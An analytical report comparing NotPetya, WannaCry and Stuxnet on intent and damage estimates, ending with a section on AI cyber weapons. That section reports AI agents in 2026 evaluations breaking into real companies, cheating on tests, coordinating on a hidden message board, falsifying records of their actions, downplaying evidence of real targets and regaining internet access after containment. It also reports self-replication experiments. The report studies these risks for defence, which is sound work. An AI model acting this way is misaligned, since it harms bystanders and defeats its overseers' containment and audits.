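Cisco Talos saw no new organisations become infected after the attackers restored the server's settings. This is weak evidence that the attackers could control the outbreak, because Talos's sensors cover only some networks and many companies had probably disconnected by then.

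### What the governments allege

On 15 February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. The British government also named Ukraine as the main target that day, and attributed the wider spread to the worm's design. Both governments accused Russia of not caring about the damage elsewhere. Neither said that Russia wanted that damage, which would be harder to support.

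The indictment of October 2020 is less consistent about intent. It describes the June attack as an attack on Ukrainian organisations, and says that it hit other countries because NotPetya was "designed to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims". That could mean that the officers meant to hit those victims, or only that they wrote malware that spreads by itself. Elsewhere it lists NotPetya's "hundreds of worldwide victims" among those the unit "targeted". It alleges more generally that the officers acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties and critical infrastructure worldwide", which again describes recklessness.

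The indictment also alleges that two of the officers and others celebrated after the attack on 27 June. It doesn't specify the hour or whether they knew Maersk had been hit, so they could have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine.

### What the code can show

Some features of NotPetya are good evidence of what its makers wanted, but mostly about the kind of damage, not its location.

| Feature | What it shows | What it leaves open |
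|---|---|---|
| No way to recover the data | The makers wanted destruction, not ransom | Whose data they wanted to destroy |
| Search limited to connected networks | They chose not to attack the whole internet | Whether they wanted to spare outsiders, or found company networks more useful |
| Address lists taken from servers | They wanted as much of each company as possible | Whether they considered how many countries that covered |
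| Up to an hour before the restart | They gave each copy time to spread before its victim noticed | Whether they also meant it as a limit |
| No known check of country, language or company | They did not try to confine it | Whether they wanted foreign victims or ignored them |

Microsoft regarded NotPetya's time limit as a restriction on the worm's reach. The limit did stop old copies from spreading, whereas copies of WannaCry kept spreading for months. But each new copy of NotPetya started its own countdown, so the limit did not cap the total number of infections, and the worm needed only seven minutes to spread through Maersk's network.

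NotPetya did not check a computer's location, and this is the most informative feature about its makers' intent because they knew how to write checks. The program looked for antivirus software from Kaspersky and Symantec and behaved differently when it found it. A test of the computer's language settings would have been no harder to write. It would have been imprecise, since an office in Kyiv may use English or Russian, but it could have spared many computers in Copenhagen.

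### The same unit's other attacks

XData stayed mostly in Ukraine because of an update its makers had not expected, so its limited spread is poor evidence that they targeted it carefully. Two later attacks are better comparisons.

Bad Rabbit broke out on 24 October 2017. Disguised as a Flash Player update on hacked news websites, it then moved through local networks using stolen passwords and EternalRomance. It hit Kyiv's metro and Odesa's airport, but most of its victims were in Russia. Researchers found similarities with NotPetya's code, and Britain later attributed the attack to the GRU. The American indictment does not list Bad Rabbit, so the evidence linking it to Unit 74455 is weaker than for NotPetya. If the link is right, the unit accepted many Russian victims only four months after NotPetya hit Rosneft, and NotPetya's Russian victims are not a sign that the earlier attack had gone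 wrong.

Olympic Destroyer had a much narrower target. According to the indictment, the unit began preparing it in December 2017, around the time the International Olympic Committee barred Russia from competing under its own flag at the Winter Games in South Korea. By 21 December the officers were inside the network of a company that ran computer services for the Games. They spent weeks reading its network plans and collected passwords from more than 16,000 computers and servers. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony, they used one of the company's own accounts to release the wiper.

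Olympic Destroyer could also copy itself. Each copy added any passwords it stole to its list before spreading, so the next copy had more to try. It disabled thousands of computers at the service company and the organising committee, but the indictment mentions no damage at unconnected companies. The officers had also tried to make the code look North Korean.

The unit could evidently choose its victims, both before and after NotPetya. In December 2016 it cut power to part of Kyiv for an hour by attacking one transmission company. NotPetya seems to have been less selective because the unit's task was different. The officers had to control one organisation's computers to disrupt a ceremony or a power grid, but they could disrupt Ukraine's economy through a program that most of its businesses ran. Choosing among those businesses would only have meant more work.

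### The response, and whether it could deter a repeat

The February 2018 statements were part of a coordinated campaign. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp count the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ukraine, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania among the governments that blamed Russia. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Latvia issued statements of support. Only Estonia, and later the European Union, referred directly to international law, and no government called the attack a use of force under the United Nations Charter.

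The White House promised "international consequences". When a reporter asked what they would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018. The European Union followed in July 2020, three years after the attack, and the United States issued its indictment that October.

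These measures have little effect on the officers as long as they stay in Russia, and they came too late to influence the unit's next operations. Olympic Destroyer struck six days before the White House statement. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018) reported that the group tried to install a new backdoor in April 2018, two months after the statement. The indictment also accuses the unit of an attack in October 2019 that defaced about 15,000 websites in Georgia. In 2025 ESET reported that the unit was using another new wiper.

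Still, no wiper attributed to the unit since 2017 has spread through foreign companies on NotPetya's scale. HermeticWiper, which Microsoft tentatively linked to the same unit, came with a worm that spread only within local networks. The threat of punishment may have made the officers more careful about bystanders, though it did not stop them from attacking Ukraine. They may equally have feared drawing NATO into the war in 2022, or wanted to keep their access to networks secret for longer. By launching NotPetya, they had lost the backdoor in M.E.Doc and with it a way into most Ukrainian businesses.

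Danzig's point that deterrence does not prevent mistakes also applies to NotPetya. If the officers misjudged the worm's reach, threatening them helps only if it makes them test more carefully next time. In their statements, the governments condemned the result but did not name the precautions that would have made the attack less reckless, such as a list of companies to exclude.

### Evidence that could still emerge

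The mission order would be the best evidence, as Schouwenberg says, particularly if it included a list of targets or an estimate of how many foreign companies the attack would reach. But investigators could learn a good deal without it.

American prosecutors evidently have some record of the registration numbers the officers looked up. If they include those of Maersk's Ukrainian branch or other foreign companies, the officers knew who would receive the worm. If the officers looked up only ministries and banks, it is more plausible that they didn't know, though they could have found the other names as easily.

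The French server's records, if they still exist, would show whether it withheld NotPetya from anyone. M.E.Doc's customers could also supply part of the answer. A company that had the backdoor and contacted the server during the attack, but never received NotPetya, might have been on a list of exceptions. A technical failure could explain one such case, but several such companies with Russian owners would suggest that the makers had thought about whom to spare and had left Maersk off the list.

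## How large the damage was and how well it is known

NotPetya probably cost the most of the three attacks, and Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz almost certainly cost the least. But the commonly quoted totals for the 2017 outbreaks, $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, rest on very little published work. The evidence is better for some victims, mainly English hospitals and companies that had to report losses to shareholders.

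| | Computers infected | Usual estimate of total cost | Insured losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | At least 100,000 | None | None reported |
| WannaCry | 200,000 to 2 million | $4 billion | $50–60 million |
| NotPetya | Tens of thousands or more | $10 billion | Over $3 billion |

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) chose these cost estimates from 93 he found for 24 major cyber events since 1998. Many of his sources are popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which may repeat one another's numbers. The insured losses come from *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 briefing by Verisk, an insurance data company. Johansmeyer co-headed the unit that published it, so the last two columns are not fully independent.

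### The cost of idle copies

Nobody seems to have estimated what Stuxnet cost its unintended victims. No physical damage is known outside Natanz, and the worm is not among Johansmeyer's 24 events, each of which cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. With 100,000 infected computers, the average loss would have had to be $8,000 per computer to reach that threshold.

At $50 an hour, two hours of cleaning per computer would cost $10 million in total. Some owners surely paid more, because they had to stop machinery to check it or because the worm kept crashing their computers. But even ten times that total would be $100 million, a small fraction of the usual estimate for WannaCry.

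### Counting WannaCry's victims

The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, reports that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Other counts range from 230,000 infected computers to one or two million "affected" systems.

The counts differ partly because "affected" can include computers that the worm reached but whose files it never locked, since Hutchins had already registered its web address. Outsiders also tend to count internet addresses rather than machines, though an office may share one address and a laptop may use several in a week.

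Even officials who could contact the victims directly could not tell exactly how many WannaCry had reached. In England's National Health Service (NHS), the worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Computers at another 21 trusts contacted the worm's web address but did not lock. Either the worm had arrived too late to do harm or security staff were testing the address, and NHS England does not know which explanation applies to each trust.

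Another 46 trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and others shared data with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

### What happened in the hospitals

During the WannaCry attack, five NHS trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected other equipment to protect it. At least 139 people with possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled.

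NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, excluding follow-up visits and any cancellations identified after 18 May. Its total of 19,494, often quoted as a count, is an estimate based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records from April to June 2017 instead. They compared the change at infected trusts with the change at other trusts in the same week:

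effect = (infected trusts, attack week − normal weeks) − (other trusts, attack week − normal weeks)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals alike, such as a national dip in demand. The researchers also allowed for weekdays, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day than expected. Planned admissions fell by 9 percent and emergency admissions by 4 percent. These trusts also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments over the week. That figure is compatible with NHS England's estimate, which also covers the other trusts.

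Ghafur and colleagues multiplied the lost activity by standard NHS prices, such as £97.50 for an outpatient appointment, and estimated a cost of £5.9 million, with a 95 percent confidence interval of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. The loss to the NHS as a whole may be smaller. When an infected hospital diverts an ambulance to a comparison hospital, activity falls at the first and rises at the second, so the method counts the same patient twice. Across all trusts, they found no significant change in total activity.

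### Whether anyone died

The study found no difference in deaths in accident and emergency departments. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. The study's attendance figures imply about 28 infected trusts with such departments, so the upper limit amounts to

0.1 × 28 × 7 ≈ 20 deaths over the week.

The study therefore rules out a large number of extra deaths in those departments, but not a small one. It did not cover deaths elsewhere in the hospital or patients whose treatment came too late. Staff whose computers were down might have been unable to record safety incidents, which weakens the audit office's finding that no NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

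*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (2023) found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher than other hospitals in 2017. If 100 is the national average, as is common for such indexes, that means roughly 7 percent more deaths over the year. One week's disruption could have caused all of these extra deaths only if deaths that week had risen to more than four times their normal level, which people would have noticed. More likely, the affected hospitals differed from the others in some way the study did not capture.

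### Why the government's figure is £92 million

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put WannaCry's cost to the NHS at £92 million, more than 15 times the later estimate by Ghafur and colleagues. Most of the difference is the cost of IT work, which they did not count.

| | Department | Ghafur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patient care | £19 million | £5.9 million |
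| IT support during the attack | £0.5 million | Not counted |
| IT recovery afterwards | £72 million | Not counted |

To estimate the cost of lost care, the department assumed that the attack disrupted 1 percent of all NHS services, including family doctors, for a week. Ghafur and colleagues measured activity, but only in hospitals. The department also assumed the £72 million for recovery, based on the size of each organisation and how badly the attack disrupted it. It had collected no systematic data on actual costs and had only a few anecdotal reports.

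One of those reports came from Barts Health in London, which estimated its loss at £4.8 million. If all 34 infected trusts had lost that much, the total would have been £163 million. Barts is one of England's largest trusts, so most of the others probably lost less, and £92 million is at least plausible as an order of magnitude.

The worldwide estimate of $4 billion is harder to check. It comes from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. Reuters (2017) gave a figure of $8 billion in July, in a story about a report that Cyence co-wrote. Spread over 230,000 infected computers, $4 billion is about $17,000 each. Maersk lost about $300 million to NotPetya and replaced 49,000 computers. That is roughly $6,000 each, even though the attack stopped much of its business. The $4 billion estimate is probably too high, unless WannaCry infected far more than 230,000 machines.

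### Where the ten billion dollars comes from

The White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018 and described the harm only as "billions of dollars in damage", according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware*. Johansmeyer attributes the $10 billion figure to a White House estimate that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that August. Nobody seems to have published the calculation behind it.

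Johansmeyer considers $10 billion credible partly because the other estimates are close to it. But he admits that one of those, $8 billion, came from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. He also excluded the range of $3 billion to $57 billion given in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021). That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, though it may fairly reflect how little is known about the damage.

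Adding up the companies' own losses is a better test. Most of the lower figures below come from *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of supply chains. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*, a report, gives the higher figures for Merck, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser and the only figure for Saint-Gobain. Verisk supplied the higher figure for FedEx. Maersk's lower figure comes from the insurance magazine Leader's Edge, and its higher one from the podcast Darknet Diaries.

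| Company | Lower figure ($ million) | Higher figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | 670 | 870 |
| FedEx (parcels) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | 384 | 384 |
| Maersk (shipping) | 250 | 350 |
| Mondelez (food) | 180 | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | 117 | 129 |
| Nuance (dictation software) | 92 | 92 |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | 43 | 43 |
| WPP (advertising) | 15 | 15 |
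| Total | 2,151 | 3,071 |

These nine companies account for between 22 and 31 percent of the $10 billion. Even their figures don't all measure the same kind of loss. Beiersdorf said that 35 million euros' worth of sales had moved into the next quarter, so those sales were delayed rather than lost. Merck's $670 million covers only 2017.

In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces the estimate that Ukraine lost $560 million, or 0.5 percent of its economic output, to the country's finance minister, who called it the "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer finds no method behind the figure and thinks the true amount could be as low as $200 million. Money is a poor measure of the harm, though. Greenberg told Darknet Diaries that the attack shut down 22 banks and hit four hospitals in Kyiv, and that a health ministry official went from one broken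 cash machine to another while trying to get home and buy food.

Johansmeyer's tally for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a military research group, came to $4.9 billion, including losses in Ukraine. It included about $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data, which is roughly twice the usual estimate of the company's loss. His total still leaves about $5 billion unexplained. Another 50 companies would have had to lose $100 million each, or 5,000 companies $1 million each, to account for the difference.

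Johansmeyer assumes that the remaining victims lost little, because large listed companies would have had to disclose serious losses. But Greenberg points out that the known victims are mostly those that had to tell shareholders, and that the full list may never become public. There were certainly other victims, but thousands of million-dollar losses outside Ukraine would probably have left more evidence. A total of $3 billion to $5 billion in direct losses is better supported than $10 billion.

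### Losses passed on to customers

The higher figure would be easier to defend if it included losses at companies that NotPetya never infected. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, looked for such losses. They started with eight publicly traded companies that had reported damage (all those in the table except Saint-Gobain) and found their customers in a commercial database of almost a million business relationships. They compared those customers with similar firms that did not buy from the eight.

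The customers' profits fell by an estimated $7.3 billion in total, about four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies lost. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The affected customers drew on cash and bank credit, which allowed them to maintain investment and employment, and they were later more likely to drop the supplier that had been hit. The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers, or on the customers' customers.

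The estimate depends on whether the comparison firms show how the customers would have done without the attack. Because the study centres on only eight companies, an unrelated problem at a few large customers could distort the result. The database also covers mainly large listed firms, so it misses small ones such as an importer whose container was stuck at a Maersk terminal. Some of the $7.3 billion may also have gone to other companies, since customers that could not ship with FedEx may have paid a competitor.

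The direct and passed-on losses total $9.1 billion. The White House estimate of $10 billion is close to this, but it was made before the study and there is no sign that it included customers' losses, so the two figures may not cover the same losses.

### What the insurers disputed

Insurance claims are useful evidence because a company has to document its losses to an insurer that has a financial reason to dispute them. About 85 percent of NotPetya's insured loss fell on property policies that insurers may have written without considering cyberattacks. More than 80 percent came from two large claims.

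Merck and the food company Mondelez both had "all risk" property insurance. Mondelez's policy with Zurich explicitly covered damage to data and software from malicious code. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp describe how insurers refused both companies' claims under a clause that excluded "warlike action" by a government or sovereign power. Several governments had blamed Russia, which helped the insurers, but none had called the attack warlike.

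Merck won in 2021, when a court held that the exclusion applied only to traditional forms of warfare. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024. Mondelez and Zurich settled in 2022 without disclosing the terms. The courts interpreted the exclusion but did not rule on the size of the loss, so their rulings do not confirm the $1.4 billion of property insurance that Johansmeyer counts for Merck.

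The Carnegie Endowment (2020) wrote that it was still unclear how insurance could or should cover state-sponsored attacks. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required specialist cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If an attack like NotPetya happened again, a company in Merck's position could therefore face a different argument, particularly over whether damage to Ukraine's services rules out a claim by a company in New Jersey. Insurance records might also include less of the damage.

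### Which ranking holds up

Stuxnet clearly cost the least of the three, since no reasonable estimate of its cleanup cost brings it near the other two. The usual ranking of NotPetya above WannaCry is less certain. It would be wrong if NotPetya cost $4 billion and WannaCry $8 billion, and Verisk mentions that some people believe WannaCry cost more.

Insured losses from NotPetya were more than 50 times those from WannaCry. Without NotPetya's two largest claims, the ratio is still about 10 to 1. However, WannaCry hit many public bodies and smaller organisations that may have had no suitable insurance and no duty to publish their losses. NotPetya probably cost more overall, and its worst-hit victims clearly suffered more damage than WannaCry's.

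The number of infected computers is a poor guide to harm. Stuxnet infected at least 100,000 computers and left nearly all of them working, while 49,000 infected computers at one shipping company were enough to disrupt ports on several continents. Harm depended more on what the payload did and whose computers it reached. Slammer is a partial exception, since it had no payload and still cost about $1 billion by the usual estimates.

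WannaCry is the closest comparison, because it reached some computers before Hutchins registered its address and others afterwards. The early copies locked hospital staff out of patient records and scanners, while later copies did not lock anything.

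## Whether these cases predict what AI-driven weapons will do

The 2017 outbreaks are a poor guide to how fast an AI-driven weapon would spread, because the AI agents researchers have tested move between computers far more slowly than NotPetya did. They are more useful for predicting how people might lose control of one. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during civilian security tests, and at three of the four developers the cause was an internet connection that nobody had checked.

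An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses an action, then uses the result to choose the next one. WannaCry, by contrast, followed the same programmed steps on every computer.

### The argument that AI makes escape worse

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that AI agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations without human direction could cause a catastrophe if militaries used them.

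Dubber and Lazar begin by contrasting software with physical weapons. A drone that stops obeying orders soon needs fuel, ammunition or repairs, so the harm it can do resembles that of an industrial accident. Software needs none of these. By their figure, WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt when something blocked it. An AI agent that could plan and copy itself around the world would be much harder to stop, because defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

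Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim AI cyber agents at power, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these is a useful way to coerce an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a weapon that retaliates even if an enemy has cut the government off from it. This is the most worrying design in the paper, because a government that has been cut off cannot call the weapon back. Dubber and Lazar also think an arms race would push governments to deploy agents before testing them fully.

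The weakest step in the argument is the claim that software has no equivalent of fuel. A small worm runs on almost any computer, but a capable AI model needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity, and somebody else owns those chips and can switch them off. The $14 billion figure is also doubtful, since it is close to the sum of the two usual estimates. The argument would be nearly as strong with a third of that amount.

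### Fragility, size and a ban

Critics could say that AI models are too fragile for this work, since they fail in unfamiliar situations and an enemy can feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow known formats, and that WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide without any intelligence. The second point gives their argument little support. Those worms were reliable partly because they had so few decisions to make, whereas an agent can choose wrongly at every step. But a fragile agent can still harm bystanders, for example by mistaking a hospital's network for a military one.

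Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them moving. The reply is that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could install the full model only on powerful machines and leave small programs elsewhere. The comparison with theft is weak because a thief copies the data out once, while a spreading agent has to copy its model to one powerful machine after another and then keep their expensive chips busy. The idea of leaving small programs on the other machines is stronger, and researchers have since shown that it works.

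Dubber and Lazar also doubt that governments could ban such agents. They argue that inspectors could not verify a ban, because showing them an exploit makes it useless, and that criminals would ignore the ban. This argument is mostly convincing. But they also ask governments not to give such agents to proxy groups, and that rule would be about as hard to verify.

### The claim that AI weapons would stay on target

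In *Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning*, Sherman and Jordan-Zoob predict that AI cyber weapons, unlike Stuxnet, "will move only as intended", but they give no reason. They wrote the article as Duke University students for the magazine of AFCEA, an American association for military communications. They also warn that these weapons could make mistakes, that enemies could steal them, and that many learning algorithms are black boxes.

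A better argument for their claim is that an AI agent could check who owns a computer, which Stuxnet's spreading code did not do. The agent could read the files on a machine, work out that it belonged to a steel company with no connection to uranium enrichment, and leave. It could also notice that a health ministry depended on the mail server it was about to wipe. Experiments are needed to show whether agents would do this reliably.

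### People using AI

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks scenarios in which AI acts alone distract from attacks people are already carrying out. He expects attacks on industrial equipment to kill people, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Financial Times analysis.

The same article cites figures from Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense, whose team counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. None of the cases the team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. The count grew by an average of 36 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. It will grow by 41 percent in 2026 if the current pace continues, so AI has not clearly changed the trend.

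AI has changed how some criminals work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder whose AI agents stole thousands of logins in under six hours, fixing technical problems without an operator. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worried more about criminals than about AI getting out of control.

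Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a danger that combines both concerns. The worst scenario he considers reasonable is an accident involving a more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya that uses some AI but is probably not fully automated. Lee disagrees with Dubber and Lazar less than it seems, because a person can launch a weapon deliberately and then lose control of it.

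### Tests of self-copying

In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a server and set up a working AI model on it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate rose from 6 percent for an Anthropic model released in May 2025 to 81 percent for its successor, released in February 2026. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 percent in seven months. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and counting those runs as failures lowers the two newer results to 72 and 15 percent.

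In the 81 percent of attempts that succeeded, Anthropic's model installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than a copy of itself. It had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The copy was therefore only as capable as Qwen. The best Qwen model succeeded in 33 percent of its own attempts. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step.

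Suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows by a third each hour, and one copy becomes 100,000 in

ln(100,000) / ln(1.33) ≈ 40 hours.

A worm like that would spread more slowly than Code Red but still faster than many security teams could respond. It would need 100,000 badly protected servers with suitable chips, though, and Air and colleagues think finding them would be the main obstacle. Their own targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, no defences and a stored password that gave full access to the machine, and the agent knew the address in advance.

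Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tried a more varied network of 33 machines, sealed off from the outside. Their worm ran its model on captured computers with powerful chips, and copies on smaller devices sent their questions to those computers. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent. (The paper also says that it took control of 73.8 percent of the network. That is 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm found. Of 33 machines, it is 70 percent.)

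Going from one copy to about 21 in a week means doubling every day and a half on average. NotPetya doubled about every 27 seconds at Maersk. A worm slows down as it runs out of machines to infect, so the small network exaggerates the difference, but not by enough to matter.

Both teams instructed their agents to spread, so the results show how well models can do this when told to, but not how likely they are to try on their own. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to copy themselves had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

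### The break-ins of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets. In 2026, models from four companies entered real systems during these tests. The tests were civilian, and nobody had ordered an attack on the victims. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Meta statement quoted by Willison (2026), and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

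| Developer | What failed | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models exploited unknown flaws in a service that connected the sealed test system to the internet | A security alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular, a testing company, ran tests with the internet connected by mistake | A review of old test records, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | The same kind of mistake at Irregular | Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July |
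| Google | The same kind of mistake at Irregular | Irregular told it in late July |

The last three rows describe one containment failure that affected three developers, so the four companies listed are weaker evidence of a general problem than four separate failures would be. The OpenAI case is different because its models broke through a barrier that was supposed to contain them.

OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another as well as from the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had helped break into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

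The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had impossible tasks, and they had quickly found a way to produce the answers. They carried on because they wrongly concluded that the grading program would also check how they had got the answers. The attack on Hugging Face came from their efforts to learn how the grading worked, and it would not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. OpenAI did not connect its own test with the breach until 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI had a tool that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble,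 but was not running it on these tests. The company says the tool's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI had about seven weeks between the first signs and the alert, so speed was not the main problem. In this respect the case resembles Stuxnet, which went undetected for a year, more than WannaCry.

In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In September, it added a fourth incident and withdrew its July explanation. It now thought that the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The victims Anthropic was able to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions.

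Google said its model stopped in all three cases. The company had decided not to publicise them and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected the models to the internet.

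The developers point out that these models were running without the usual safeguards and had been told to hack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The tests are a better guide to weapons than to everyday products, because a military agent would also be told to hack something and its owners would probably remove safeguards that block hacking.

### What changes when the weapon can adapt

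Before both 2017 outbreaks, Microsoft had released a patch that blocked EternalBlue on the computers that installed it. Guan and colleagues argue that patching has been enough to stop worms because each carries a fixed set of exploits, while an AI agent can look for another way in. They overstate the contrast, since NotPetya could also reach patched computers with stolen passwords. But their worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but an agent might need only days, which would leave defenders less time to patch.

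Adaptation also makes a weapon harder for its makers to predict and control. They can read a worm's instructions and test them on a replica of the target, but an AI agent may act differently each time it runs. Copies of an agent can still make the same mistake. In all four runs of one Anthropic test, the model attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target.

### What changes when the weapon is large

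Slammer fitted into 404 bytes. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes at least

119 × 8 / 1 ≈ 950 seconds, or 16 minutes,

and the destination needs the right chips. This makes control easier, because there are fewer places to search and more signs to look for. Many small devices may also depend on one powerful computer, so disconnecting that computer could disable them all until they find another.

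The advantage is shrinking. The Qwen model that succeeded most often was one of the smaller ones and ran on a single chip. An agent can also run its model on its makers' computer and send only instructions to the victims' machines, but then the makers can switch the agent off.

### Written limits and learned ones

Stuxnet's expiry date applied to every copy, and analysts could read it in the code. An AI model learns its limits in training, and nobody can look them up in the same way. The best evidence of how well those limits hold comes from Anthropic's reruns of its worst incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers added hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm and mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable. In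 a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

Another Anthropic model did stop on its own during a real break-in, after concluding that the target had nothing to do with its exercise. In reruns from the same point, it usually continued. An agent may therefore be capable of the judgement needed to keep a weapon on target, which Sherman and Jordan-Zoob's claim requires, but not use it reliably.

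Makers can also put written limits around a model. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when run with the instructions and controls of its public product. An expiry date in the program that runs the model would be simpler, but an agent with full control of a computer might be able to change that program. The OpenAI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they checked. Learned limits make control harder unless the makers also set written limits that the agent cannot access.

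### Stolen exploits and stolen models

EternalBlue lost much of its value when Microsoft repaired the flaw it exploited. No patch exists for a stolen model, which keeps its general ability to find flaws after defenders have repaired any particular one. Dubber and Lazar warn that a thief could rebuild a military agent from its weights alone. Safety training offers little protection, because whoever holds the weights can train it away. File size doesn't do much to prevent theft either, since 119 gigabytes fits on a portable drive, the kind of device Peter Williams used to take exploit code from Trenchant.

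Theft of a model may matter less if comparable models are free. Both self-copying experiments used models that anyone can download. Guan and colleagues withheld mainly the surrounding software, which gives the model technical information and tracks what it has learned. They credit that software with making a small model dangerous. An agency might guard its model's weights carefully and still lose this software, which is much smaller. Losing either one is harder to repair than losing a tool that doesn't use AI.

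### Kill switches and obstacles

Marcus Hutchins stopped most of WannaCry's damage by registering one web address, because every copy ran the same check and could not change how it responded. An AI agent might try to get around such a check. OpenAI's rebuild of the affected service in July incidentally erased the message board, but agents had a new board and had regained internet access by 8 July, the day the company lists the rebuild as complete.

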